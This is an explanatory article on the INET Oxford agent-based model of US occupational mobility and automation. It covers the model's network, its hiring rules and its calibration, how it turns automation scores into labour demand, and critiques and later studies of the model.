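# The INET Oxford network model of occupational mobility and automation

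## The question and the network of moves between occupations

The INET Oxford network model of occupational mobility and automation is a computer model of the US labour market. It simulates what happens to workers when automation lowers demand for some occupations and raises it for others, and estimates the resulting unemployment in each occupation over time. R. Maria del Rio-Chanona built it with J. Doyne Farmer, François Lafond, Penny Mealy and Mariano Beguerisse-Díaz at the University of Oxford, four of the five at the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET) at the Oxford Martin School. They posted a preprint, *Automation and occupational mobility*, in June 2019 and published the article, *Occupational mobility and automation*, in the *Journal of the Royal Society Interface* in January 2021. The two versions share a design, but some of their results differ. Limits on workers' movement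 between occupations raise unemployment by roughly 25% in the preprint and roughly 29% in the article.

When the project began, researchers already had several ways of scoring how exposed an occupation is to automation. The best known was Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's probability of computerization, an estimate of how likely it is that computers could technically take over an occupation. Such a score describes the occupation, but what happens to its workers also depends on which other occupations they can move into and who else will be competing for the jobs that remain.

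del Rio-Chanona and colleagues illustrate the point with statistical technicians and childcare workers. Frey and Osborne's estimates give the technicians the higher risk. Yet a technician who loses a job may have skills that fit a range of safer and growing occupations. Childcare workers face little direct threat from software, but people displaced from other occupations may be able to do childcare, and if enough of them apply, existing childcare workers will find it harder to get their next job. The first kind of harm is direct displacement: automation removes the worker's own job. The second is indirect displacement, in which automation removes somebody else's job and that person becomes a competitor. The example is hypothetical, and its purpose is to show that the ranking of occupations by automation risk and the ranking by unemployment risk need not agree.

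A vacancy is an open job that an employer wants to fill. The unemployment rate is the number of people out of work and looking for it, divided by the labour force, which is those people plus everyone in employment. Long-term unemployment is unemployment lasting 27 weeks or more. The model tracks it separately because the same unemployment rate can arise from many short spells or from fewer long ones. An agent-based model assigns simple rules to many simulated individuals, here workers, and computes what happens when they all follow the rules at once. This method suits the question because indirect competition arises only when many people look for work at the same time.

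### From survey counts to links

The simulation uses a map of the moves workers can make between occupations, called the occupational mobility network. Its nodes are 464 US occupations, and each link has a weight based on how often workers moved from one occupation to the other.

The procedure comes from an earlier work by three members of the same group. In 2018 Mealy, del Rio-Chanona and Farmer, in *What you do at work matters*, took monthly data from the US Current Population Survey, a government household survey that records respondents' occupations, for January 2010 to January 2017. For every pair of occupations i and j they counted the people who switched from i to j. Call this count T_ij. They then divided it by T_i, the number of people who left occupation i for any other:

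P_ij = T_ij / T_i

The result is the share of people leaving occupation i who went to occupation j, which can differ from the share going from j to i. Suppose that 80 people move from i to j and 80 move from j to i. If 100 people left i in total and 800 left j, the link from i to j has a probability of 0.8 and the link from j to i has a probability of 0.1.

These probabilities cover only people who changed occupation, and many people who change jobs do not. A cashier leaves one shop and starts at another. To allow for this, the 2021 model adds to each occupation a link that leads back to itself, with a self-loop weight r, and scales the other links down to make room:

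A_ii = r, and A_ij = (1 − r)P_ij for every other occupation j

In the model, r, the weight on staying in the same occupation, is 0.55. If 100 surveyed workers left an occupation, 80 of them for occupation B and 20 for occupation C, the weight on B is 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36 and the weight on C is 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.09. The three weights add up to one.

The value of r is based on the share of US workers who keep the same occupation from one year to the next, about 81%. This share differs from r because most of the workers it counts never changed jobs, and r covers only those who did. If a share c of workers change jobs, each once a year, and a fraction 1 − r of them also change occupation, then the share of all workers who keep their occupation is 1 − c(1 − r). Setting this equal to 0.81 with r at 0.55 gives c = 0.19/0.45, or about 42%. The inferred value of r is sensitive to c. If 35% of workers changed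 jobs in a year, the same 81% would imply an r of about 0.46, and if half of them did, 0.62.

Using one value of r for all 464 occupations is a strong simplification, since surgeons and cashiers, for example, behave very differently when they leave an employer. The supplementary material includes a check in which r varies between occupations. The preprint defines r as the probability that a job changer applies for a vacancy in her old occupation, while the article defines it as the probability that she remains there. These probabilities would be equal only by coincidence, because workers in the model also consider how many vacancies each occupation has when they apply.

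The researchers coloured the network by probability of computerization, so one map shows both which occupations are exposed to automation and where their workers could move. Occupations with similar probabilities tend to cluster together, so a worker in an exposed cluster can move mostly to other exposed occupations. But some occupations differ sharply from their neighbours, and the researchers expect strong indirect effects there, because a safe occupation surrounded by exposed ones is the natural destination for workers displaced from them.

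### What a recorded move measures

The network is built from past moves between occupations and is used to infer which moves workers can make in future. How far that inference is justified depends on why people made those past moves.

If moves followed skills closely, the record of past moves would be a good guide to what is feasible, so Mealy and colleagues tested whether they do. They took 332 work activities from O*NET, a US database of what each occupation involves, and marked which occupations include each one. Their measure of similarity gives more weight to sharing a rare activity than a common one. An activity that 100 occupations share has a weight of 0.01, while one that only four share has a weight of 0.25. For each pair of occupations, they added up the weights of the shared activities, divided the sum by the number of activities in each occupation in turn, and kept the smaller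 result. Other things being equal, two jobs that both involve researching healthcare issues therefore count as more similar than two that both involve directing an organization's operations.

Similarity based on shared activities predicted moves between occupations. It had a correlation of 0.301 with the transition probability and alone explained about 9% of the variation. It also predicted moves better than O*NET's list of ten related occupations for each job, which analysts compile as advice for career changers, even when the similarity measure was limited to ten neighbours per occupation for a fair comparison. In a regression over 215,296 pairs of occupations, controls for job family, education and pay explained almost nothing. The number of people employed in the two occupations explained 11.1% of the variation, slightly more than the 9.4% for shared activities. All the variables together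 explained 20.1%.

The low figure in one way supports the Oxford approach. A network built from skills alone would miss most of what steers people between occupations. Mealy and colleagues list wages, education, location, and the supply of and demand for labour among the missing influences. Recorded moves include the effect of all of these without anyone having to measure them. But this also makes a weak link harder to interpret, since it may reflect a licence that takes years to earn, low pay, or little hiring in the destination occupation between 2010 and 2017.

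The model may send too many displaced workers to large occupations and too few to small ones that would suit them, because it probably counts an occupation's size twice. A transition probability is high partly because the destination is large and hires many people, whatever their previous occupation. Workers in the model also favour occupations with many vacancies, and large occupations usually have more of them.

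If nobody in the survey moved from one occupation to another, T_ij is zero and no simulated worker can make that move directly. There are 214,832 possible moves among the 464 occupations, and a sample survey is bound to miss some of the rare ones. Evidence from France nonetheless suggests that most real barriers are severe. Bocquet (2025) studied a French occupation network with few links, in which occupations with similar skills and tasks form clusters connected by "bridge" occupations such as logistics technician and sales assistant. In French employer-employee data, workers were 95% less likely to switch between two occupations when experts did not consider the move feasible, after controls for conditions in both occupations. A sparse network is therefore realistic in its general shape, even if a survey cannot establish every individual link.

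The formula for T_ij counts all changes of occupation equally. A promotion, a voluntary career change and a new start after a layoff each add one. But the model uses the resulting links for people who have lost their jobs, and they cannot necessarily follow the path of a colleague who was promoted. The model also gives all workers in an occupation the same links, so generalists and specialists both get the occupation's average prospects. It identifies workers only by their last occupation, so an accountant who takes a warehouse job and then loses it searches as a warehouse worker. Koca, by contrast, used German employment records to estimate a model in which people differ in how their abilities carry over to other occupations. In that model, generalists fared better than specialists after a simulated AI shock.

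### Links that never change

The links between occupations are meant to describe the years 2010 to 2017, but the model keeps them the same through a transition of around a decade. Their weights are fixed, and no occupation appears or disappears. This would be harmless if automation changed only the demand for workers in each occupation, but it is less so if automation also changes what those workers do, because the distances between occupations then change too.

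*Labor-Market Adjustment to Technological Change* (Dupuy, Raux and Signorelli, 2026) examines the spread of digital skills during the 2010s. It describes each occupation by the skills that US employers asked for in online job advertisements from 2011 to 2019, and measures how close that profile was to the profile of IT occupations at the start of the period. Two occupations count as digitally close if they are at a similar distance from this fixed IT profile. By 2019, 65% of occupation pairs had moved closer together on this measure and 35% had moved apart.

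To see whether workers responded, the study used French payroll records, which cover nearly the whole workforce, to count moves among 385 occupations and in and out of employment. Using American job advertisements to explain French moves makes it less likely that the moves caused the change in skills. The study fitted a gravity model, which relates the flow between two occupations to the distance between them after allowing for how easy each one generally is to leave or enter. With overall skill distance also held constant, a fall of one standard deviation in digital distance was associated with about 10% more moves between the two occupations.

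Dupuy and colleagues used a simulation to make the comparison that matters most for a fixed network. They estimated that the changed distances between occupations produced 21% as much movement as shifts in labour demand, the only force that drives the Oxford model's automation scenarios. The figure was 50% for high-skill workers and only around 10% for low-skill workers. The extra moves were disproportionately into growing occupations. Slightly less than half of the increase in movement reflected workers being more productive in their new jobs. They think the rest probably includes better information and weaker psychological barriers.

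If automation in the Oxford scenarios worked as digitalization did, the fixed links between occupations would make the adjustment look harder than it is, especially for high-skill workers. For low-skill workers, the fixed links would be a fair approximation. But automation may work differently. The skills that did most to make occupations more similar in the American job advertisements included SQL, a language for querying databases, and Microsoft Office, which are useful in many jobs. A technology that removed common tasks and left each occupation with its specialized ones could make occupations less similar, and the fixed links would then make the adjustment look easier than it is.

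According to Revelio Labs' *AI Prompts a Rise in Career Changes* (2026), about 38.5% of people who switch jobs now also change job category, up from 35% in 2019. Revelio's job categories differ from the model's 464 occupations, so the 38.5% figure can't show whether r should be 0.55, but the rise is a reason to doubt that any single value will hold for a decade. Revelio Labs also found that AI and data-centre technician roles have had some of the fastest growth in arrivals from other careers since 2023. A network with a fixed list of occupations can represent these roles only as part of an older occupation, with that occupation's existing links.

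Gaur (2026), in *On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths*, points to a different omission. Young workers often take a first job partly for what it teaches them, as when a financial analyst learns the skills of a financial manager. Gaur used a large set of LinkedIn résumés to estimate how experience in one occupation builds skill for another, and put the estimates into a model of the whole labour market in which young people choose a first occupation. In this model, automating one occupation can lead to more automation further up the same career ladder, presumably because fewer people gain the necessary experience. But young workers also change their first choice, which over the longer run reduces the effect of automation exposure on relative wages and spreads the gains more evenly across workers with different skills.

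Neither response can occur in the Oxford model. Recorded moves from analyst to manager set the weight of that link, which stays the same even when analysts' jobs vanish. The model also only moves a fixed population between employment and unemployment, so it has no school-leavers who could avoid a crowded occupation and no retirements to shrink it. Gaur's results concern long-run wages, which the Oxford model leaves out, so they do not show how much its unemployment figures would change if it allowed these responses. But they suggest that the fixed network is most reliable for the first years after a shock, when most people looking for work have already chosen their careers.

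## How workers lose jobs, apply and are hired

The simulation moves workers across this fixed network in steps of 6.75 weeks, just under eight a year. During each step, some employed workers lose their jobs (separation) and employers open new vacancies. Everyone who began the step unemployed applies for one job. Employers fill each vacancy by choosing one of its applicants at random, and vacancies without applicants stay open.

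People who lose their jobs during a step cannot apply for new ones until the next step, and new vacancies are also closed to applications until then. Every spell of unemployment therefore lasts at least one step. The 27-week threshold for long-term unemployment equals exactly four steps, so workers reach it after only a few failed applications.

Three accounting equations keep track of each occupation:

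- Employment changes by the number of people hired into the occupation minus the number separated from it.
- Unemployment changes by the number of people separated from the occupation minus the number of its unemployed workers who find a job anywhere.
- Vacancies change by the number that employers open minus the number they fill.

When an unemployed person whose last job was as a dispatcher becomes an electrician, unemployment among dispatchers falls by one, employment among electricians rises by one, and electrician vacancies fall by one.

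### Turnover and adjustment

Separations and vacancies each have two causes. One is random turnover, which happens regardless of the state of the economy. In their preprint, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues set the chance that a worker loses her job this way at δu = 0.016 per step, and the corresponding rate for new vacancies at δv = 0.012 per employed worker. Neither rate varies by occupation.

The other cause is adjustment toward target labour demand, the number of workers an occupation should have, which the researchers impose from outside. The model compares the target, d†, with realized labour demand, d, which is employed workers plus open vacancies. If realized demand is too high, employers separate extra workers. If it is too low, they open extra vacancies. The parameter γ = 0.16 sets the speed, at roughly 16% of the gap per step. With e for employment, the extra chance of separation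 is

α = γ × max(0, d − d†) / e

and a worker's total chance of losing her job is δu + α − δuα. The last term avoids counting a worker twice if both causes strike in the same step. The formula for vacancies has the same form, with the gap reversed.

In an occupation with 1,000 workers and 20 vacancies, realized demand is 1,020. If target demand is 900, on average 16 workers lose their jobs through turnover and another 19 through adjustment toward the target, while turnover opens 12 vacancies. If target demand is 1,140, turnover still removes 16 workers on average, and employers open about 31 vacancies.

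In the first case, employers advertise 12 new jobs while separating 35 workers. They cannot cancel their 20 existing vacancies, because a vacancy in the model disappears only when someone fills it. Real employers in a shrinking occupation can withdraw advertisements before they dismiss anyone, so the model probably relies too much on separations when demand falls.

The turnover rate also implies less occupational change than the data. At 1.6% per step, about 12% of workers lose a job in a normal year. Nobody in the model goes straight from one job to another, so at most about 12% can change occupation in that year, but the researchers chose the self-loop weight r to match an annual rate of 19%. Their formula for r in the preprint assumes that every unemployed worker starts a job in every step, but only about three in ten do at the model's normal unemployment rate.

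### Where people apply

An unemployed worker from occupation i applies to occupation j with probability

q_ij = v_j A_ij / Σ_l v_l A_il

where v_j is the number of vacancies in j and A_ij is the weight of the network link from i to j. The sum runs over all occupations and makes the probabilities add up to one. Consider again a worker whose weights are 0.55 for her own occupation, 0.36 for B and 0.09 for C. If all three have ten vacancies, she applies in those proportions. If C has 100 vacancies and the others still have ten, her chance of applying to C rises from 9% to about 50%, and her chance of trying her own occupation again falls to 30%.

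Under this rule, where workers apply depends on vacancies but not on competition, pay or distance. If a thousand other people apply to C, she still applies there half the time.

Employers in the model also ignore applicants' previous occupations. A former dispatcher who applies for an electrician's job is as likely to get it as a former electrician who applies. Changing occupation is therefore difficult only because of where people apply.

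Recorded moves are an imperfect measure of workers' preferences, because a move requires a vacancy and an employer's acceptance as well as an application. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues acknowledge that they use observed moves as a proxy for relative preferences because the survey does not record applications. The network therefore omits months of failed applications to an occupation that rejects outsiders, while a worker who took the only job on offer appears to have preferred it. As with the size of occupations, the rule counts hiring conditions twice. Dividing recorded moves by past vacancies could correct for this, but it would require vacancy data for each occupation, which were not publicly available.

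The researchers compared the moves that the model generates with the empirical network and found a correlation of 0.97, according to the preprint. Multiplying by vacancies therefore barely distorts the overall pattern. But a high correlation is expected because the network is an input to the model, and the correlation depends mostly on the largest links. It does not show that people would apply in these proportions after a large shift in demand.

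del Rio-Chanona and colleagues limit each worker to one application per step because it simplifies the mathematics. Berryman (2025), in *An agent-based model of the labour market*, extends the model to allow several applications, search by people who still have jobs, and a role for wages.

### Expected hires

Suppose that s people apply to an occupation with v vacancies, and each picks one of the vacancies at random. The chance that one applicant misses a particular vacancy is 1 − 1/v, so the chance that all of them miss it is (1 − 1/v)^s. For large numbers this is close to e^(−s/v). The expected number of vacancies with at least one applicant, and therefore the expected number of hires, is

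v(1 − e^(−s/v))

Suppose two occupations have 100 vacancies each. If 200 people apply to one and 50 to the other, employers hire about 86 and 39 people, or 126 in total (the figures are rounded). If 125 people apply to each, employers hire about 143 in total. Both cases have the same total numbers of applicants and vacancies, but the uneven split leads to 17 fewer hires because too many people compete for jobs in one occupation while vacancies in the other attract nobody.

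Even in the balanced case, 57 vacancies stay empty and 107 people stay out of work because applicants do not coordinate their applications. The model would therefore still have some unemployment even if everyone could do every job.

In the complete network, the comparison case in which every occupation is linked equally to every other, people apply in proportion to vacancies, so every occupation has the same number of applicants per vacancy. Under the hiring formula, no other distribution of applications produces more hires for given totals of job seekers and vacancies. The real network can therefore only raise steady-state unemployment in this model, and the data on job moves determine by how much.

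### Equations in place of simulated workers

Simulating the whole US labour force of about 150 million people would be slow, because the computer has to draw every job seeker's choice and every employer's pick at every step. In a plain-language account from May 2021, del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues say an alternative is also useful because it can be hard to tell which mechanism in a simulation produced a result.

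Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues replaced the model's random draws with their expected values. For example, if 1,000 workers each have a 1.6% chance of separation, the calculation subtracts 16 workers instead of drawing at random for each one. This gives 1,392 equations, three for each of the 464 occupations, which always produce the same answer from the same starting point. Most of the published results come from these equations, according to the documentation for the researchers' code.

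The error from this shortcut shrinks in proportion to the number of workers. To check it, the researchers ran ten simulations with 1.5 million workers, about a hundredth of the real labour force. In the preprint's comparison of four occupations, the two methods agreed closely on average, even for aircraft assemblers, who had a target of only 66 workers at that scale. Individual runs fluctuated much more for the assemblers than for larger occupations. The article gives the smallest suitable labour force as about 1.4 million, a size that allows regional versions. The agreement between the two methods means that the equations solve the model accurately, but it does not test whether the model describes the labour market.

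When target demand is constant, expected employment, unemployment and vacancies eventually stop changing. Researchers can calculate this steady state numerically for the real network and with a formula for the simpler complete network.

### Fitting the Beveridge curve

The researchers set the parameters using the Beveridge curve, the relation between the vacancy rate and the unemployment rate. When vacancies are plentiful, people find work quickly and unemployment is low. In a recession vacancies fall and unemployment rises, and a recovery reverses both. But at any given vacancy rate, unemployment tends to be higher in the recovery than it was in the recession, so the economy's path forms an anticlockwise loop on a graph with unemployment on the horizontal axis.

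The researchers fitted the model to the US loop from December 2007 to December 2018. They made total target demand rise and fall as a sine wave, with every occupation moving in proportion. Judging by eye that the period covered three quarters of a business cycle, they set the full cycle at 14.6 years. They then searched exhaustively through combinations of the size of the wave, δu, δv and the length of a time step, and chose the combination whose loop overlapped most with the real one. The 6.75-week time step therefore comes from this fit, not from data on how often people apply for jobs.

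The wave selected in the search had an amplitude of 0.065. According to the preprint, raising the amplitude by 10% raised the best values of δu and δv by about 6%, while lowering it by 10% raised δv by less than 5% and left δu unchanged. The step length stayed the same in both cases. The fit is therefore fairly stable under small changes in amplitude.

The researchers had no data on γ, so they left it out of the search and set it at ten times δu. They reasoned that employers should adjust to demand faster than random turnover occurs. When they tried five and twenty times δu instead, automation changed occupations' unemployment by similar percentages.

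The level of unemployment is much more sensitive to γ. Because δu exceeds δv, random turnover removes more jobs than it opens. Adjustment has to make up the difference, but it opens extra vacancies only while realized demand is below target. Realized demand in each occupation therefore stays permanently below target. In the preprint's steady-state equations, this shortfall is (δu − δv)/(γ(1 − δv)) times the occupation's employment, or about 2.5%. Halving γ doubles the shortfall and, on the complete network with the other parameters unchanged, would raise unemployment from 4.1% to about 6.3%. Doubling γ would lower it to about 3.1%.

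### The cost of restricted movement

With the fitted parameters and constant demand, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues find steady-state unemployment of 4.1% on the complete network and 5.3% on the real one, which is 29% higher. The preprint gives the difference between the same two rates less precisely, as 25%. Long-term unemployment is 2.1% on the real network, about double the 1.0% on the complete one.

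The article's discussion attributes more than a quarter of steady-state unemployment to the network, which is slightly too high. The network adds 1.2 percentage points, or about 23% of the 5.3% unemployment rate. The same increase is 29% of the lower rate of 4.1%.

Total target demand equals the labour force, so in the steady state the number of unemployed people equals the number of vacancies plus the permanent shortfall. The shortfall is about 2.4% of the labour force on either network, while vacancies are about 1.7% on the complete network and 2.9% on the real one. Restricted movement adds unemployed people and unfilled jobs in equal numbers. Economists call this mismatch, and it shifts the Beveridge curve away from the origin.

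The complete network, which the researchers describe as a labour market without skill restrictions, also removes workers' tendency to stay in their own occupation. A worker's own occupation has a weight of 0.55 on the real network, but only 1/464, or about 0.2%, on the complete network, the same as every other occupation. An unemployed nurse is then no more inclined to look for nursing work than for welding. The 29% therefore combines the effect of this tendency with that of barriers between occupations. A comparison that kept the 0.55 and spread only the remaining 0.45 evenly would separate the two effects.

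### How much the fit proves

The researchers present the Beveridge curve as a test of whether the model behaves reasonably. It is a weak test, because they tuned four quantities in the model to reproduce one loop. Matching the loop is still some evidence for the model, since a badly built model might have failed to match it under any parameters. The curve also describes the whole economy, whereas the model's main purpose is to predict unemployment in particular occupations.

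Economists have usually explained the Beveridge curve's outward shift after recessions by a structural change that makes it harder to match workers with jobs. In the model, the curve still loops anticlockwise even though the network and all the parameters stay fixed. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues take this as support for the rival view that the business cycle alone can produce the shift.

The loop's anticlockwise direction depends on δu being larger than δv. In the preprint, the researchers lowered δu from 0.016 to 0.012 in small steps while raising δv from 0.012 to 0.016. The loop narrowed, reversed and widened again, and it ran clockwise whenever δv was larger. With the two rates equal, it ran clockwise on the real network and formed a figure of eight on the complete one. In the model, a business cycle can thus produce an anticlockwise loop without structural change. Showing that this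 happened in the United States after 2009 would require evidence for the two rates that is independent of the loop.

The researchers acknowledge that the model may overfit the Beveridge curve, so its parameters may capture peculiarities of one episode. They therefore recalibrated δu and δv by a method that does not use the curve. The exact estimates of automation's effect changed, but they report that the overall results for occupations and for the whole economy still held. This supports the model better than its match with the curve does, although it supports the general pattern more than any particular percentage. They also suggest calibrating the model to changes in employment by occupation during past recessions, which would test it at the occupation level, where it makes its predictions.

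In *Neural Network-Based Parameter Estimation of a Labour Market Agent-Based Model*, Lopes Alves, Dyer and colleagues (2026) tested whether the parameters can be recovered from data. They ran the model many times with different values of δu, δv and r, and trained a neural network to infer the values from the output. They then gave the network output generated with the original Oxford values. For an artificial labour market of ten occupations, the estimates concentrated around the true values. They repeated this with all 464 US occupations over 600 time steps, or about 78 years, and again recovered the original parameters. The estimates of δu and δv had a correlation of only 0.24, so the method could largely distinguish the two rates.

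The "observed" data came from the model itself, so the exercise shows that the parameters can be estimated, but not whether the Oxford values are right for the United States. Lopes Alves and colleagues say they assumed the model was correctly calibrated because they had no real time series. The neural network also used far more data than the original calibration did: employment, unemployment, vacancies and labour demand for every occupation in every step. Its success therefore does not mean that a single Beveridge curve is enough to determine the same parameters.

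## How Frey and Osborne's estimates become changes in labour demand

For their main automation scenario, the Oxford researchers derived each occupation's target labour demand from Frey and Osborne's probabilities of computerization, first published in the 2013 working paper *The Future of Employment*.

### Seventy labels and 702 scores

Economists had generally expected computers to replace people only in routine tasks, which a programmer can write out as explicit rules. Frey and Osborne argued that machine learning had extended automation beyond these tasks, because computers could now infer the rules from data. They thought that, given enough data, engineers could already automate almost any task that didn't involve one of three bottlenecks. The first was perception and manipulation, since robots struggled to recognize and handle irregular objects in cluttered places such as homes. The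 second was creative intelligence. Programs could easily produce novelty, but nobody could specify clearly enough what makes a new idea valuable. The third was social intelligence, which people use to negotiate, persuade and care for others. Frey and Osborne expected these bottlenecks to protect jobs for a decade or two.

Frey and Osborne chose nine O*NET variables that measure how far an occupation depends on abilities such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. Machine learning experts read task descriptions for 70 occupations and labelled each one automatable or not. In *The future of employment*, the journal version of the paper, Frey and Osborne (2017) scored 702 occupations with a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical method that learns from the labelled examples how the label varies with the nine variables. It then estimates the probability that "automatable" is the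 right label for any other occupation.

Most scores are close to one end of the scale or the other. Telemarketers, tax preparers and data entry keyers score 0.99, while electricians and childcare workers score below 0.2. Frey and Osborne used these scores to estimate that 47% of US jobs were exposed to automation. The classifier was trained on experts' judgements of 70 occupations, so any mistake the experts shared about those occupations carries over to the rest.

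### From a probability to a share of working hours

Dispatchers have a score of about 0.72, which is the probability that computers could technically do their job. The score doesn't measure the probability that employers will automate dispatching, which also depends on costs and institutions, or the share of dispatchers' working hours that would disappear.

The Oxford model needs automation levels for each occupation, but it uses Frey and Osborne's scores, which measure technical feasibility. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the scores as automation levels for simplicity. In their scenario, automation therefore removes 72% of the hours that dispatchers work.

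This substitution can distort the scenario in two directions. The experts labelled each occupation as either automatable or not, so a score of 0.72 is an estimated probability that computers could take over the whole occupation. Replacing that uncertain outcome with its average makes occupations look more alike than they would probably turn out to be. But employers rarely adopt everything that is technically feasible, and incomplete adoption would make the real differences smaller.

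### Sharing out the remaining hours

To get from automation levels to jobs, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues assume that everyone in the economy ends up working the same, shorter hours. Let e_i be employment in occupation i before automation, p_i its automation level and x the hours each person works. The occupation starts with x·e_i hours of work and keeps x·e_i(1 − p_i). Adding up the remaining hours in all occupations and dividing by the labour force, L, gives the new hours per person. Dividing each occupation's remaining hours by that figure gives its new target labour demand:

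d_i = L · e_i(1 − p_i) / Σ_k e_k(1 − p_k)

Take an economy with three occupations of 100 workers each, all working 40 hours a week.

| Automation level | Weekly hours before | Weekly hours after | Target demand after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4,000 | 400 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 4,000 | 3,600 | 180 |

Automation removes half of the work, so 6,000 hours remain for 300 people and the working week falls to 20 hours. The first occupation loses 80 jobs and the last gains 80. The middle one loses half its work but stays the same size because its automation level equals the average.

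In this scenario, workers have to move only if automation affects occupations differently. If it removed 90% of the work in all three occupations, each would keep its 100 workers, now on a four-hour week. A weaker technology that affects occupations unevenly can therefore cause much more disruption than a powerful one that affects them equally.

Target demand depends on the ratio between the shares of work that remain in different occupations, so a gap of 0.1 between two automation levels matters much more near the top of the scale than near the bottom. For two occupations of 100 workers each, levels of 0.05 and 0.15 give targets of about 106 and 94, while levels of 0.85 and 0.95 give 150 and 50. The scenario is therefore most sensitive to errors in the highest scores. If the average level is 0.5, an occupation scored at 0.99 keeps 2% of its jobs, whereas one scored at 0.90 keeps 20%.

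The amount of reallocation depends heavily on treating feasible automation as actual automation. If employers adopt only half of what is feasible, the levels in the three-occupation example fall to 0.45, 0.25 and 0.05. The targets become about 73, 100 and 127, and the number of jobs that shift falls by two thirds, from 80 to 27.

### Thirty years, mostly ten

Target demand does not jump to its new level. The researchers follow studies of how technologies spread, in which adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. This gives an S-shaped curve:

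d_i(t) = d_i(0) + (d_i − d_i(0)) / (1 + e^(−k(t − 15)))

t is the number of years since the start of the automation shock, d_i(0) is the initial target, d_i is the final target from the formula above, and k = 0.79 sets the steepness. The preprint omits the minus sign from the exponent, which would make demand start at its final level and end at its initial one.

The shock nominally lasts 30 years, but about 96% of the change comes between years 10 and 20. In the occupation that shrinks from 100 jobs to 20, the target is still 98 after ten years. It is 60 at the midpoint, when it is falling by almost 16 jobs a year, and 22 after twenty years. Actual employment lags behind the target as employers adjust.

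Frey and Osborne gave their horizon only as "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". The Oxford researchers also ran versions lasting 20 and 40 years. In every version, labour demand in all occupations follows the same curve at the same time, so new jobs become available at the same rate as old ones disappear. If the losses came first, displaced workers would have to wait for the openings.

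### Would the number of jobs stay the same?

del Rio-Chanona and colleagues justify the constant number of jobs by history. Automation is an old process, they argue, and it has not so far caused persistently high unemployment. Unemployment rates show no long-run trend, while the working week has become much shorter and people have moved into new occupations. The assumption also has an analytical use. With as many jobs as before, any rise in unemployment must come from the difficulty of moving people into them.

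Shorter hours keep total employment constant in the scenario and also create all of the growth in individual occupations. In the three-occupation example, no occupation has more work after automation than before. The one that grows from 100 people to 180 has 10% fewer hours of work, which employers divide among more people. If everyone still worked 40 hours a week, the three occupations would support only 10, 50 and 90 jobs, leaving half the labour force unemployed. Employers could instead spread the remaining hours among their existing staff, who would work 4, 20 and 36 hours a week in the three occupations. Nobody would then need to move. The researchers chose a scenario between these extremes, and the amount of reallocation they simulate depends on that choice.

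The scenario requires the working week to halve within about a decade, but hours have historically fallen more gradually. Employers would also have to recruit and train newcomers while giving experienced staff less work. Whether people could afford to work half as much would depend on hourly pay, which the model does not include.

Economic theory also gives reasons to expect total labour demand to change. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review that the model's lead author wrote with a different team, explains that the change depends on how far productivity gains raise demand and on whether new tasks appear. Automation can create jobs in one industry by making goods cheaper in another, because richer households may not buy many more refrigerators but do tend to spend more on health care. It can also do little for demand, as when firms install machines that are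 only slightly cheaper than the workers they replace, which Daron Acemoglu and colleagues call "so-so automation". The review cites research by David Autor and colleagues finding that in recent decades the innovations that raise demand for labour have not kept pace with those that reduce it.

These arguments concern which occupations grow as well as how many jobs there are. In the Oxford scenario, an occupation grows if its automation level is below average, even if nobody wants more of what its workers produce. The researchers also ran the model with total target demand 5% higher and 5% lower, which tests the effect of the total but not of this rule for which occupations grow.

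### Scores averaged from activities

The second automation scenario uses the suitability-for-machine-learning scores developed by Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock. They asked workers on a crowdsourcing platform to rate how suitable individual work activities were for machine learning, on a five-point scale. They combined the ratings into a score for each occupation, giving more weight to more important activities. The Oxford researchers divided these scores by five to obtain automation levels between zero and one.

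The lowest rating on such a scale, a one, becomes an automation level of 0.2 rather than zero, but this does not affect target demand. Rescaling the scores so that the lowest rating became zero would multiply every occupation's remaining hours by 1.25, and the formula cancels any factor that all occupations share.

The scores vary much less than Frey and Osborne's because each one averages an occupation's activities, and nearly every occupation mixes activities that suit machine learning with others that don't. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues take this mix as a sign that employers will redesign many jobs instead of eliminating them. Concierges and mechanical drafters share the highest score, 3.90, which corresponds to an automation level of 0.78. If the average level were 0.7, those occupations would keep 73% of their jobs. Target demand therefore shifts only slightly in this scenario, and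 total unemployment barely changes.

An average over activities is more like a share of work than Frey and Osborne's probability is. But it is still a rating of suitability, and the raters knew more about jobs than about machine learning. They may also have understated the potential for automation because they feared for their own work.

### Whole occupations or separate tasks

Frey and Osborne's experts had to judge each occupation as a whole. The main objection to this came from Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, who argued in 2016 that people with the same job title do different things, and that many of them do some tasks that are hard to automate. Using workers' own reports of their tasks, they estimated that about 9% of jobs were at high risk of automation, on average across 21 OECD countries.

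Frey and Osborne disagreed that counting tasks gives a better answer. In *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2024), they point out that nobody automated lamplighting by building a robot that could carry a ladder and climb a lamppost. Engineers changed how street lighting worked, and lamplighters were no longer needed. Counting the lamplighter's automatable tasks would have suggested that the occupation was safe. This is a good defence of asking about whole occupations, but it does not help the Oxford model much, because the probability that an occupation will disappear is not the share of its hours that automation removes.

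In the same article, Frey and Osborne revised their view of which work is safe from automation. In 2013 they had rated journalists, scientists, software engineers, art directors and architects as low risk, so these occupations gain target demand in the Oxford scenario. By the time of the article, language models could write code and hold persuasive conversations, which weakened the creative and social bottlenecks. They still expected long-standing relationships built on personal contact, radical creative breakthroughs and manual work in unstructured places to remain human, and they expected telemarketers, travel agents and call-centre operators to vanish. They also suspected that language models were near the limit of what they could do, which later models have disproved.

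Newer measures of exposure change the ranking more. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues compared several measures with median wages. Frey and Osborne's scores have a correlation of −0.56 with the logarithm of wages, so low-paid occupations look most exposed, while the suitability for machine learning scores have almost none, at −0.07. The correlation is +0.54 for a measure by Edward Felten and colleagues, which links AI applications to the abilities that occupations require, and +0.42 for one by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, which is based on whether a language model could halve the time a task takes without loss of quality. If the Oxford researchers used either of the last two measures as automation levels, target demand would tend to shift from well-paid occupations toward low-paid ones, the reverse of their main scenario.

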